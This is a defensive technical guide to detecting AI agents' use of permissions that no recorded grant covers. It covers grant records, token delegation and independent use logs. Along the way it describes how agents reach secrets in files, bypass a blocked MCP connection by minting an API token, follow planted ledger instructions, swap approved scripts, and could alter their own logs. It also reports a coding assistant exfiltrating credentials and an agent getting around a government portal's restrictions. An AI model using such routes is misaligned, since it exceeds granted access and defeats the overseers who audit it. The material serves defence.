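# Detecting permission use by AI agents that no recorded grant accounts for

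## What it means for an agent to use a permission no one granted

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions, such as reading files, querying databases, sending messages or changing settings, and other programs carry them out on someone's behalf. Organisations give agents access to their systems and usually intend that access to have limits. An agent can exceed those limits without breaking into anything if it can reach a working password or key that nobody meant it to use. Detecting such use afterwards means comparing what the agent did with what someone approved. Computer systems normally check whether a credential is valid, which establishes neither of these things.

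### How an agent acts on other systems

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, the software that runs the agent, passes on its tool calls and usually writes the agent's own log. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the sequence. The harness gives the model a list of tools, and the model outputs a structured call, such as the name of a database tool and a query. The harness then executes the call and returns the result to the model, which can use it to form the next call.

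A database receives an agent's request with a credential attached, such as a password, a token or an API key (a fixed secret string that a program presents instead of logging in), and never deals with the model itself. What the agent can do therefore depends on which credentials it or its harness can reach, and instructions in the prompt do not change that. Silverlock writes in *The Agent Access Model*, a reference design published by the network company Cloudflare, that prompts forbidding an agent to touch production systems help shape its behaviour, but that text planted in the data the agent reads can override those prompts.

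Giving an agent a person's password would let it do everything the person can do, for as long as the password lasts. OAuth 2.0 is the standard way to avoid this. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, explains it with a printing service that needs a customer's photos from a photo-sharing site. The customer logs in at an authorization server, a system the photo site trusts, and approves the request there, so she doesn't have to give the printing service her password. The authorization server then issues the printing service an access token, a string that stands for a particular scope and lifetime. The printing service presents the token to the photo site, which hands over the photos if the token is valid. South (2025) observes in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, that an agent takes the printing service's place in this arrangement.

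For detection, the approval matters more than the token that carries it. A grant, in the sense that matters here, is a recorded decision by someone entitled to make it that a named agent may perform stated actions for a stated time. Its scope is the actions, resources, arguments and period it covers. (Hardt's "authorization grant" is something narrower, a credential that the client exchanges for an access token.)

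Agents often reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between AI applications and the servers that offer tools. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) builds on OAuth. Over HTTP, the client sends an access token with every request, and the server must reject a token that has expired or was meant for another server. But the specification makes authorization optional. Tool servers that communicate through a program's standard input and output, typically on the user's own machine, should take their credentials from the environment, meaning settings the surrounding session already holds. This doesn't require an authorization server, so there may be no recorded grant. South also points out that MCP's authorization governs the link between the agent's client and the tool server, while how the tool server then logs in to a service such as GitHub or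 Salesforce often depends on custom code.

### Permission, grant and use

Permissions, grants and uses are easy to confuse. A permission is the technical ability to perform an action on a resource, whether or not anyone approved it. A grant is the recorded approval, and a use is the action itself.

Silverlock gives a sample grant that lets one agent, on one task, read three database tables (A, B and C) for ten minutes. Suppose the agent's credential also opens table D. If the agent reads only A, B and C within the ten minutes, it has more permission than it was granted but hasn't used the excess. The credential should still be narrowed. If the agent reads table D, or reads table A again in the eleventh minute, it has used a permission that no grant covers.

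An agent can also do damage using only the permissions it was granted. Silverlock's example is a finance agent that compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers every night and may, for defined exceptions, open a vendor support case. An attacker plants a line in a ledger memo telling the agent to attach the full account history to a support case. Someone had approved the support operation for the task, so an agent that complied would be misusing a granted permission. Surapani and colleagues treat this as a version of the confused deputy, an old problem in computer security in which someone without authority tricks a program with legitimate authority into using it for them. Silverlock's design closes the support route once the agent has fetched protected data.

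A little notation shows how the cases relate. Let *P* be the set of privileged actions an agent can perform, *G* the set its grants cover and *U* the set it performed, each with its resource and time. A privileged action is one the organisation has decided needs a grant, such as reading restricted data, changing access rights or sending data outside. An agent cannot complete an action it had no ability to perform, so *U* lies within *P*. Then:

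- excess permission is *P* \ *G*, everything the agent can do that no grant covers;
- ungranted use is *U* \ *G*, everything it did that no grant covers;
- misuse of a grant falls within *U* ∩ *G*, where the agent did something it was approved to do.

Ungranted use always involves excess permission. A review of permissions can therefore establish the limits of what might go wrong, and removing excess permission prevents ungranted use, but an inventory of permissions cannot show whether the agent used the excess. Misuse involves a permission the agent was granted, so comparing the finance agent's actions with its grants would not flag its support case, however bad it was, and detecting it requires other controls.

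Two cases complicate the definition of a grant. If a manager approves an agent's action aloud and doesn't record it, the action will look ungranted although nobody did anything wrong. An employee may also approve an action, even in writing, without having the authority to. Both cases are common enough in offices that anyone building a detector should expect them.

### How ungranted use arises

Agents have a proper way to get more access during a task. Under the MCP specification, a server that receives a token with too little scope should refuse the request and list the scopes it needs. The client can then ask the authorization server for a broader token, and that server can put the request to an approver and keep a record. An agent uses a permission no one granted when it gets the extra access some other way.

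**An agent may find a credential in a file.** Development folders, chat transcripts and configuration files hold many working secrets, and reading files is most of what a coding agent does. Agents also save secrets to files themselves. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that when a developer answers a prompt from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with "Yes, and don't ask again", the program saves the exact command, including any password in it, to a settings file in the project folder. The security company Apiiro found 2,539 sensitive secrets in public copies of such files. That figure counts public leaks, not use by agents, but any later session with access to the folder can read a saved password, even though the developer approved only the command.

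**Rights inherited from whoever launched the agent.** An agent that an administrator starts from her own terminal commonly runs with her rights. Even if she holds a grant for each of those rights, the agent has no grant of its own. South notes that services often log a call an agent makes for a user exactly as if the user had made it, so investigators cannot tell the two apart. Some organisations are content to let an agent do whatever its user may do. That policy is defensible, but it has to exist as a grant with a scope, or every action the agent takes under it is ungranted.

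**A grant can expire while the credential still works.** If an approval runs until Friday but the API key behind it has no end date, the agent can still use the key on Monday. Silverlock observes that long-lived keys outlast the short tasks they were issued for and remain in memory, logs and environment variables. OAuth reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Hardt's framework allows refresh tokens, which a client uses to get new access tokens after the old ones expire. It also allows signed access tokens that carry their own authorization data. A server that checks only the signature and expiry date of such a token will not detect that someone revoked the grant early.

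An agent may be able to get around a blocked connection by reaching the same resource another way, because a restriction usually covers only one path. If the official tool blocks a request, the agent may be able to call the service's programming interface directly, run a shell command or use a web browser. South singles out browser-controlling agents because they bypass the authorization controls on programming interfaces altogether.

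**A new account or token.** An agent with the right to create accounts can create one with its own permissions, which nobody requested for the agent. Revoking the agent's original credential may not disable the new one. MCP once relied on a mild form of this, dynamic client registration, which let any client register with a server and obtain credentials. South objected that an open registration endpoint produces clients with no record linking them to an accountable person or organisation. The July 2026 revision of the specification deprecates the mechanism but keeps it for older authorization servers.

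### Two reported cases

TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports two observations by NordLayer that show several of these routes in ordinary office work. In one, a quality assurance engineer asked an AI coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions pointed the assistant to a GitLab access token in a configuration file, which also held production passwords, a token for the internal human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. In ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an external AI service. When it worked in a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, it dumped all the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed more credentials.

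This case is not clear-cut, because somebody wrote the instruction that led the assistant to the file, which gave at least informal approval for fetching the GitLab token. Nothing in the account suggests that this approval extended to the other secrets or to the environment variables. TechRadar does not report that the assistant ever logged in to the human resources system or to production, but it did read restricted data and send it outside, and in doing so gained the ability to do much more. As far as the account shows, ten sessions passed before anyone acted on it, and the assistant's own acknowledgement is not a reliable means of discovery.

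In the other case, an employee wanted an assistant to fetch pages from Confluence, the company's documentation platform, but the company's official MCP connection appeared to block them. It was the employee who proposed a workaround, asking whether creating an API token would provide another means of access, and the assistant confirmed that it worked. The employee may have been allowed to read those pages, but that does not entitle them to lift a restriction on what the company's agents may read. The request combined an alternative route, a newly created token and inherited rights.

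NordLayer sells AI Scout, the monitoring product that produced both observations. TechRadar's *'What companies are facing today is an AI zoo'* covers the product's launch. NordLayer benefits from such stories and names neither customer, and two anecdotes can't show how often this happens. The anecdotes are still useful examples because both could happen with ordinary systems and no malicious user.

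### Why an access check passes these requests

The system that holds the data runs a check at the moment of use, but that check may not catch every use of a permission no one granted. The Agentic AI Foundation divides the labour roughly as follows: the authorization server determines who the caller is and what it was granted, and the server with the data determines whether the token is valid there and whether policy allows the call. An MCP server that follows the specification rejects tokens that are expired, meant for a different server or too limited in scope.

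Each of those tests the credential, and in the cases above the credential passes. The token from the settings file is genuine, the administrator's session is hers, the old API key has no end date, and Confluence receives a working token from a user it recognises. Surapani and colleagues describe the weakness of static API keys as "possession suffices", because the service cannot distinguish the intended agent from anything else that holds the key. OAuth tokens can share the problem. Model Context Protocol (2026) warns that attackers can use tokens stolen from a client's storage or a server's cache or logs to reach protected resources.

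Using a permission no one granted can take no more than a leaked token. The Hacker News' *Leaked n8n API Tokens Exposed Live Instances to Credential Theft* (2026) reports that the security company GitGuardian collected tokens for n8n, a workflow automation platform, that people had committed to public GitHub repositories, and sent a read-only request with each. Of 896 reachable installations, 321 accepted at least one leaked token. GitGuardian then showed, on its own test installation, that an attacker could use other credentials stored there through documented functions, without exploiting a software flaw. The callers in this test were researchers, not agents, but a server that accepts a bearer token does so regardless of who sends it.

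A better check binds a token to a cryptographic key that the harness holds, so that a copy found in a file is useless without the key. This deals with stolen tokens, but Surapani and colleagues point out that proof of possession does not show that the model chose an action for an authorised purpose. Silverlock proposes a stricter check, in which the harness compares every action with the task's grant and denies any action the grant does not name. On the paths this check covers, an attempt to read table D would be refused, so no ungranted use would occur. Silverlock notes that the guarantee holds only if the agent cannot get around those paths, and with Confluence the agent did get around them.

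### The order of work

Someone has to use records to settle afterwards what the access check cannot. The organisation first records every grant with its request, reason and approver, because it needs that list to identify a use as ungranted. It also records every privileged action in a log that neither the agent nor its harness writes. It protects both sets of records, because an agent with more permission than anyone intended may be able to reach the logs. Then it matches uses against grants. Matching finds only permissions that the agent has already exercised, so a separate search looks for new accounts, tokens and access rights that never went through the approval process. People investigate whatever remains unexplained, which will include permissions that someone approved in conversation but nobody wrote down. To test this process, the organisation stages ungranted uses and counts how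 many it catches.

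## Recording each grant with its request, reason and approver

To check later whether an agent's action was approved, a reviewer needs a record made before the action and specific enough to compare with it. "Email access approved for the document agent" is too vague, because it would cover both an email to the company's lawyer and an email to a newspaper.

### A filled grant record

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) works through an invented case in which a firm's agent summarises documents and emails them. Under the firm's policy P-7, the agent may email an attachment outside the firm only under a grant that a signed-in person has already approved. The grant must state the recipient and the attachment's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file that changes if the file does. The record below covers one such email. The agent, user, grant number, hash, policy and time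 of approval come from Zhao, and the other entries are also fictitious.

| Field | Entry | Question nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Grant identifier | g-5531, issued by as.example-firm.com | Which decision does a token or log entry refer to? |
| Agent and version | doc-agent, 2.4.1 | Was this the agent that held the grant, in the form someone approved? |
| Acting for | user:alvarez | Whose authority did the agent use? |
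| Request | From doc-agent, 4 March 2026, 10:01:58 UTC | Did the agent ask first, and did someone else decide? |
| Action | Send email | Did the approval cover sending, or only drafting? |
| Resource | The firm's mail service | On which system could the agent act? |
| Arguments | To counsel@example.org; attachment hash 9f2c… | Did the approval cover this recipient and this file? |
| Uses allowed | One | Did one approval serve for two emails? |
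| Stated reason | "Send the case summary to outside counsel" | What purpose did the agent give the approver? |
| Task reference | Ticket 207 | Did anyone other than the agent want this done? |
| Approver | user:alvarez, signed in, 10:02:11 UTC | Did someone entitled to decide do so before the action? |
| Policy version | P-7, version 3 | Which rules applied when the approver decided? |
| Start | 10:02:11 UTC | Did the agent act too early? |
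| Expiry | 10:12:11 UTC | Did the agent act too late? |
| Revocation | None | Had someone withdrawn the approval by then? |

The authorization server should write this record, because it receives the request and issues the token. If someone revokes the grant, the server should keep the original entry and add a new one that refers to g-5531. Deleting the original would make an email the agent sent with permission before the revocation look unauthorized. The server should also record refused and unanswered requests in the same log. Acting after a refusal is more serious than acting without asking, and a reviewer can distinguish the two only if the log includes the refusal.

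### Fields that need care

**Agent and version.** *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) requires each agent to have exactly one identifier, which must stay the same for as long as that identity exists. This draft was circulated at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes the internet's technical standards. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) adapts the draft for platforms that host many agents per customer, and adds that a platform must not reassign an agent's identifier. Otherwise, a new agent given a retired agent's identifier would appear to hold the old agent's grants.

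An agent's identifier can stay the same while the agent changes, so the record needs a separate entry for the version. The firm might replace the model or give the agent another tool an hour after Alvarez approved the request. The firm should decide in advance whether a grant still applies after such a change, because otherwise reviewers will have to guess.

The arguments worth recording are those that determine what the action does. For a payment, these are the payee and the amount; for a database query, the table and the filter; and for a change of access rights, the account and the new role. They can be hard to choose. P-7 fixes the recipient and the attachment but not the text of the email, so an agent could paste a restricted document into the body and stay within its grant.

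Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, shows that an agent can misuse an approval that covers only a description of the action. Jing built a gate between an agent and the operating system. Its first version checked only a fingerprint of the described action, so an agent could get a script approved, change its contents and then run it. In an end-to-end test, two of seven such swaps deleted a decoy file. After Jing tied the approval to the exact bytes of the file, none of the seven ran. In a set of 31 cases involving altered files and misused approvals, checking the file again just before execution raised the share blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%.

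A later version of the gate blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval, but it blocked all of them once each approval was limited to one use. Jing, an independent researcher, designed both the gate and the tests and ran them on a single Windows machine, so the percentages may not carry over to other systems. But the two failures are simple enough to expect elsewhere. If the record includes the hash and the number of permitted uses, a reviewer can find both failures afterwards, even where no gate stopped them.

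**Policy version.** Kasselman and colleagues let each organisation decide what its policy says but ask that it be versioned and open to review. Suppose the agent emailed outside counsel in March, when P-7 required a grant, and version 4 later removed that requirement. A reviewer who judged the email by version 4 would pass it even if there was no grant. The firm therefore has to keep the text of old versions as well as their numbers.

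### Why a click on "confirm" is not a grant

Many agents already ask before they act. The harness pauses, displays the command or the email, and waits for the user to click. Under section 10.7 of the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, an agent must not rely solely on a confirmation in its own interface for authorization. The confirmation must be bound to a verifiable grant from the authorization server, so a log of clicks alone cannot serve as the grant log.

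The IETF's working group on workload identity has since adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft, now named draft-ietf-wimse-aims, or AIMS. Zhao quotes the adopted text, under which confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". AIMS is still a work in progress, and its requirements apply only to those who choose to implement it.

The rule is needed because the harness draws the dialog, receives the click and logs it, and the harness is part of what a reviewer is checking. Zhao proves this with an action whose approval appears only in records that the agent and its operators write. In one possible history, a person approved the action. In another, nobody did, but the harness logged a confirmation anyway. The records are identical in both, so no check that uses only those records can establish that a person approved. An approval given at the authorization server distinguishes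 the two cases, provided that the agent and its operators cannot write to that server's log.

Approval by click also has practical weaknesses. A click shows less than a sign-in does, only that someone was at an open session. The dialog may leave out the recipient or shorten a long command. The system that holds the data or carries the email never receives the click, so it cannot act on the approval.

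Kasselman and colleagues want the agent to turn the confirmation into a request to the authorization server. One existing protocol for this is Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA). The agent asks the server for access, and the server contacts the user separately, for instance through an authenticator app on her phone. She approves or refuses there, and the agent never handles her credentials. Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that CIBA fits poorly when the need for confirmation arises mid-task, and that this may need further design work.

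Local confirmations are still worth keeping, although they can't replace a grant. In Zhao's case, the agent emails a press address after a confirmation that was logged but not backed by any grant. That log entry would help an investigator work out what happened.

### How tokens carry delegation and scope

When a grant exists, the agent's access token contains some of it. Many authorization servers issue tokens as JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), which are signed lists of named statements called claims. Under AIMS, the claim `client_id` identifies the agent and `sub` (for subject) identifies the user it acts for, and a service needs to log both.

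Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define how a client can trade one token for another, for example when a tool has to call a second service. They separate two arrangements. Under impersonation, the new token identifies only the user, and the receiving service cannot distinguish the agent from her. Under delegation, the token identifies both, with the party that is acting in a claim called `act`. For Alvarez's agent the claims might read:

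```json
{
  "iss": "https://as.example-firm.com",
  "aud": "https://mail.example-firm.com",
  "sub": "user:alvarez",
  "act": { "sub": "doc-agent" },
  "scope": "send_email",
  "exp": 1772619131
}
```

Anyone building a grant log should insist on delegated tokens, which name both the user and the agent, because a log of impersonated calls doesn't show which agent acted. A client can't obtain a delegated token by presenting only the user's token. It must also present a token for the agent, and even then the authorization server decides whether to name both.

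If the document agent hands the job to a second agent, a new `act` claim for the second encloses the claim for the first. Services must base access decisions only on the current actor and treat earlier ones as information. A reviewer can use those earlier entries to trace the job back to the original request, but Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that the standard has no interoperable rules for preserving or validating the chain across successive exchanges. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, finds no consistent way to represent the actor across different kinds of token. Both are drafts that propose remedies.

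For now, it is safer to record each token exchange in the grant log, with a reference to the grant it came from. This also helps with revocation. Jones and colleagues note that an exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so revoking the first does not by default revoke the second. The second agent may then hold a working token under a withdrawn grant, and no one can notice this unless the log connects the two.

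The `scope` entry above is a plain word, which cannot express "this file to this person". *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell) adds a parameter that can, `authorization_details`. In one example from the IETF standard, a client requests permission to initiate, check the status of or cancel a payment of 123.50 euros to a named merchant at a stated account number. A similar object for email could hold the recipient and the attachment's hash, though the firm would have to define those fields itself.

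The standard, the IETF's *RFC 9396* (2023), offers common fields such as `actions` and `locations`, and an object that uses them requests permission for every combination of their values. If a developer wants an agent to read the payroll system and write to a test system, one object listing both actions and both systems would also request permission to write to payroll. The developer needs two objects, and the grant log has to keep them separate.

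### AgentCap: one step for the decision and its record

None of the claims above holds the reason, the ticket or the policy version, so something must connect the token to the record that does. Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, put the connection inside the token. AgentCap is a layer between an agent and its MCP tools. For each call, the model proposes the tool and its arguments and declares an intent, such as "pay bill". A policy engine issues a token only if seven conditions hold:

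- AgentCap has not cut the agent off for earlier suspicious behaviour;
- the requested permission exists in the catalogue;
- the policy allows the declared intent for that permission;
- the agent's trust score, which falls after refusals and anomalies, is high enough;
- the agent already holds the permissions that must come first in the session;
- the new permission would not complete a forbidden combination;
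- sensitive arguments, such as a payee, have support in trusted context and do not come only from untrusted text.

The token lists the agent, action, resource, intent, session, expiry and maximum number of calls. A gateway checks the token before passing the call on. If one agent delegates to another, the action and resource stay the same, the call limit cannot increase, and the expiry cannot move later. The number of further delegations allowed must fall at each step.

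AgentCap decides whether to grant a permission and builds the audit record in the same branch of code, using the same values for the agent, permission, intent, token and reason. Many programs make a decision in one place and log it in another. Suresh and Gao observe that a missing logging call can then leave a decision unrecorded, and that details reconstructed later may misstate whom the decision concerned or how it came out. If AgentCap's engine approves a request, it writes the record's identifier into the token before signing it. A reviewer who has the token can look up the decision behind it, and an agent cannot point the token at a different decision without invalidating the signature. AgentCap also records each refusal with the exact reason.

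The design would need some additions to serve as the grant log described above. The token fields that Suresh and Gao list don't include argument values, so the payee would have to go in the record or in an extra field. The approver is a policy engine. The human decision happened when someone adopted the policy, so the record should name that person and the policy version. AgentCap records every decision its engine makes, but it has no record of an agent that uses a tool without going through the engine. Suresh and Gao assume that agents cannot do this.

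Suresh and Gao's evaluation mostly concerns attacks in which text the agent reads contains an attacker's instructions. On AgentDojo, a benchmark with 949 attacked tasks, AgentCap reduced the share of successful attacks from 45.63% to 5.09% with GPT-4o and from 33.23% to zero with GPT-5.4. On the 1,054 attacked tasks of InjecAgent, the share fell from 23.24% to 8.63% with GPT-4o and from 11.95% to zero with GPT-5.4. Some of the attacks that still worked against GPT-4o used arguments that the policy did not protect. Without any attack, AgentCap lowered task completion by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points. Each condition was run only once, so the random variation in these results is unknown.

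These are good results for a system that blocks actions, but they provide little evidence about the quality of its records. A suite of 593 software tests covers the audit log among other functions. Suresh and Gao did not measure whether the log was complete or whether a reviewer could use it to find an ungranted action. The case for joining the decision and the record rests on the argument about missing and mismatched log entries, which is persuasive even without those measurements.

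### Who may approve

The party that asks for access must not be the one that approves it, a rule auditors call separation of duties. An agent that is only prompted to seek approval still decides for itself whether it has received it, and may decide wrongly. Jing gave three commercial models a prompt that required explicit approval before any dangerous action, then tested each on 150 cases, five times. One model never refused outright and treated the request "please execute this" as authorization.

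Having a second agent approve requests doesn't necessarily help, because agents can approve their own requests by routing them through one another, according to an industry analysis that Jing cites. The approver field should therefore lead to a person or to a policy that a person adopted. AIMS describes a way for agents to obtain tokens on their own behalf, without a user, and P-7 excludes such grants. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that users sign in with a phishing-resistant method, such as a passkey. This matters more when an agent controls the user's browser, because the agent might otherwise click through the approval page itself.

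In the sample record, Alvarez is both the approver and the person the agent acts for. The agent doesn't approve its own request, but Alvarez is still approving work done in her own name. This seems reasonable for a document she is free to send anyway. It would not be reasonable if her approval lifted a company restriction, as in NordLayer's Confluence case. The policy has to list who may approve what, and reviewers need the list as it stood when the approval was given.

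Unanswered requests also need a rule. Jing's gate treats a request as refused if nobody answers it within a fixed time, and it doesn't attribute the refusal to any individual. Recording the refusal under the absent approver's name would falsely show that they had made a decision.

### One action or a batch

An organisation can ask people to approve each action separately or to approve a set of actions at once. With separate approval, the approver considers one recipient and one file shortly before the email is sent, and a reviewer can match the grant to a single use. But someone who approves two hundred emails a day may stop reading them. Zhao argues that approving every action invites automation bias, the habit of accepting whatever a machine proposes, and recommends having a person approve a scoped batch through the authorization server. Zhao gives no measurements to support this argument.

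A reviewer can check a batch grant if it lists its contents. Under P-7, one grant may cover several documents for one recipient, each with its own hash, so a reviewer can match each email to an entry. By contrast, a grant for "all documents in the folder" also covers files that someone adds after the approval. The limit to one recipient is sensible because a list of three documents and three recipients could be read as permitting nine emails when the approver had three in mind.

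Approving a listed batch seems better for routine work where the items are known beforehand, because it interrupts the approver less often and keeps every detail a reviewer needs. Separate approval makes more sense for actions that can't be undone and for actions whose arguments the agent works out only during the task.

### Standing grants and emergencies

Some agents do the same job every night, when nobody is available to approve it, so they need a standing grant, which covers repeated use over a long period. Such a grant is legitimate, but a broad one can make detection useless. Enlarging *G* shrinks the set of ungranted uses, *U* \ *G*, even if the agent's behaviour doesn't change. If an agent has a standing grant to "use the finance system", for example, almost nothing it does there will count as ungranted.

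The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, makes a related point in a draft framework that Jing summarises. Short-lived grants that state an intent create a record before the agent acts, which can then be compared with what the agent did. Standing privileges leave no such record. An organisation can recover part of that record by listing the tables, recipients and hours that the nightly job needs, naming a person who answers for the grant, and setting an expiry so that someone has to decide every few months whether to renew it.

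Emergencies are harder to handle, because an agent may need to restart a production service at three in the morning, when nobody with authority is awake. If someone approves the restart at nine, the agent still acted without a grant, and the record should show that. It should include both the time of the decision and the period the decision covers. Otherwise, a backdated approval would look exactly like a proper one. Neither a late approval nor a backdated one would satisfy P-7, which requires approval before sending.

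A better arrangement is for the organisation to write an emergency grant in advance. The grant permits a few named actions under stated conditions, with an alert to a person whenever an agent uses it and a required review the next day. A monitoring system or a person on call should declare the emergency, because an agent that could declare one itself would in effect have standing permission for everything the grant covers.

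### What a stated reason is worth

The reason is the easiest field in the record to fill but the least reliable, because the agent usually writes it. Suresh and Gao say that the model supplies the declared intent and that AgentCap does not treat this intent as a sign of good behaviour. AgentCap uses it only to tie a request to a purpose that the policy already allows. An agent following planted instructions can write a reason as convincing as any other agent's. The finance agent in Silverlock's example might explain that it was attaching the account history "to resolve a payment discrepancy", and an approver could find nothing odd in that.

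The reason is still useful as a record of what the agent told the approver, and a reviewer can compare it with what the agent went on to do. To count as evidence that the work was needed, it has to lead to something the agent did not write, such as a ticket, a customer order or a calendar entry. For a ticket, a reviewer would want to know:

- whether a person opened it before the agent made its request;
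- whether the agent could create, edit or reopen tickets;
- what the ticket said at the moment of approval, since someone may have changed it afterwards;
- whether the work it describes plausibly needs this action on this resource.

Software can check the first three, and the authorization server could settle the third by storing a hash of the ticket with the grant. Checking the last usually takes judgment. Kasselman and colleagues call the agent's task its mission, typically a sentence or two in ordinary language, and their draft doesn't cover how the agent gets from the mission to an access request. Someone may open ticket 207 to get a case summary to counsel by Friday, and the agent concludes that it must email a particular file. That conclusion may be wrong even if the ticket is genuine and someone did want the work done. Tickets that customers open may also contain an attacker's instructions.

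The server can prove that Alvarez's account approved g-5531 at 10:02:11, but, as Zhao points out, neither a confirmation nor a grant shows what the person understood. Alvarez may have approved the document without reading it. An organisation can reduce this doubt by storing exactly what the approval page displayed, including the file itself, since nobody can recognise a document from its hash. It can also log how long the page was open. Two seconds for a forty-page attachment suggests that she did not read it, while ten minutes could mean that she read it carefully or that she left the page open while doing something else.

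## Recording use in logs the agent does not write

The grant log records only what someone approved. To see what the agent did afterwards, the organisation needs use records, which are log entries showing that a privileged action took place. The harness's own log could supply them and is worth keeping, but a detector shouldn't depend on it.

Existing agent logs often lack information a reviewer needs. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study that replayed such logs through a program that checks rules about sequences of events. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. An agent may also be able to edit its log. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four open-source agents that run on users' own machines. In all four, the code that controls access to files runs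 with the same privileges as the code that processes incoming text. If such a harness keeps its log in ordinary files, an agent following planted instructions may be able to change it.

In Shah and Kathrotia's design, harness code rather than the model writes each record to a store the agent cannot modify, so the model cannot misreport what it did. But they assume that nobody has compromised the harness, and they acknowledge that an agent steered onto a channel the harness doesn't log leaves no record in that store. Detection therefore needs an independent record, written by a system that neither the agent nor its harness can change. Zhao proves that an agent's log cannot support a claim of full compliance without an independent record to check it against, and cites an experiment, Hearsay, in which only a log kept outside the harness exposed planted omissions and fabrications.

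### Where an action leaves a record

An action usually passes through several systems before it takes effect, and most of them can keep a log. The identity provider in the table below is the service that signs people and programs in. It is often the same product as the authorization server.

| Observation point | What it records | What it misses | Who can change the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool gateway, which sits between agents and their tools | Each tool call that passes through it, with the arguments and the decision to allow or refuse | Calls that go around it; what a script does once the gateway has let it run | The platform team; also the agent, if the gateway runs inside the harness |
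| System that holds the resource | Reads and changes by every route, under the account that made them | Which agent or person was using a shared account; where the data went next | Its administrators; also an agent with administrator rights |
| Cloud provider's control log | New accounts, keys and access rights; changes to storage and servers | Queries inside a database the customer runs; often also reads of stored files, which customers may have to switch on separately | The provider writes it, but the customer's administrators can turn parts of it off or delete saved copies |
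| Identity provider | Sign-ins, and the tokens it issues, renews and revokes | What anyone does with a token afterwards; passwords and API keys that other systems check themselves | The identity team |
| Operating system | Programs started, files opened and connections made on one machine | The content of encrypted requests; anything on other machines | Anyone with administrator rights on the machine, including an agent that has them |
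| Network edge | Destination, time and volume of traffic leaving the organisation | Traffic that stays inside; agents hosted elsewhere; encrypted content, unless the organisation decrypts it | The network team |

The last column describes common arrangements, and each organisation has to check its own. For example, a database log is not independent of an agent that signs in as the database administrator.

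### One export in six logs

Suppose a sales agent has a grant to export customers in Wales from the customer database. It exports the whole table instead, saves a copy in a cloud storage folder, makes the folder public and uploads the file to an outside analytics site. With all six logs running, the entries might be:

- 14:02:07. The identity provider issues `sales-agent` a token for the database, on behalf of `user:okafor`.
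- 14:02:09. The gateway logs a call to `export_table` for the table `customers` with no filter. It allows the call, because its policy lets this agent export tables.
- 14:02:10. The database logs a query from `sales-agent` that returned 48,112 rows.
- 14:02:31. The operating system logs that the harness created a 19-megabyte file.
- 14:02:50. The cloud control log has an entry for the folder's new access setting. It has none for the copied file, because nobody switched on logging for individual files.
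- 14:03:02. The network edge logs 19 megabytes of encrypted traffic to the analytics site, and the operating system logs that an upload program opened the file and made the connection.

The database log alone shows that the agent read every customer's record when its grant covered only Wales. The network log shows that 19 megabytes left the company, but neither log shows whether that transfer contained the customer records. A reviewer needs the operating system's record of the file to connect the database read to the transfer.

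Now suppose the agent gets the same table with a database password it found in a configuration file. It runs an ordinary database program from the command line, and the database checks the password itself, so neither the gateway nor the identity provider records the export. The database still logs a query that returned 48,112 rows, but under `reporting`, an account that three analysts also use. The operating system logs the program and the upload.

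The gateway log is the one most likely to have been built with agents in mind, but it does not record the kind of access a detector is looking for. Taking the use record from the point nearest the resource is therefore safer, because every route ends there. Zhao recommends naming a second writer for each class of consequential action. This would be the database for table reads, the mail gateway for outgoing email, and the cloud control log for changes to access rights.

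Monitoring at the network edge is most useful when nobody knows in advance which resource to watch. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine describes an incident during tests at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. The institute's monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that can hide where traffic comes from, and the team contained the incident within an hour.

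When the resource belongs to another organisation, the company running the agent may be unable to read the best log. The same article reports that an OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal on 18 June and accessed non-public files. Services Australia, the agency that had to be told, received no notice until 10 September. A company whose agents use outside sites needs its own independent record of their requests, because it can't count on reading the site's log or on the site's operator noticing a problem.

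### The minimum use record

Section 11 of AIMS, the draft standard that requires agents to obtain a grant instead of relying on a click, sets seven minimum fields for audit records. An earlier version of the draft, IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), lists them:

1. the agent's authenticated identifier;
2. the user or system it acts for, if any;
3. the resource or tool;
4. the action requested and the authorization decision;
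5. a timestamp and a correlation identifier;
6. any attestation (evidence about the state of the agent's software) or risk state that influenced the decision;
7. any remediation or revocation, with its cause.

The table below lists what a reviewer needs to compare a use with a grant, filled in for the first version of the export.

| Field | Entry | In the AIMS minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | Customer database | No |
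| Agent | `sales-agent` | Yes |
| Acting for | `user:okafor` | Yes |
| Action | Export | Yes |
| Resource | Table `customers` | Yes |
| Arguments | No filter, all columns | No |
| Outcome | Completed, 48,112 rows | No, only the authorization decision |
| Time | 14:02:10 UTC | Yes |
| Correlation identifier | `c-8841` | Yes |
| Token identifier | `t-3097`, issued under grant g-6012 | No |

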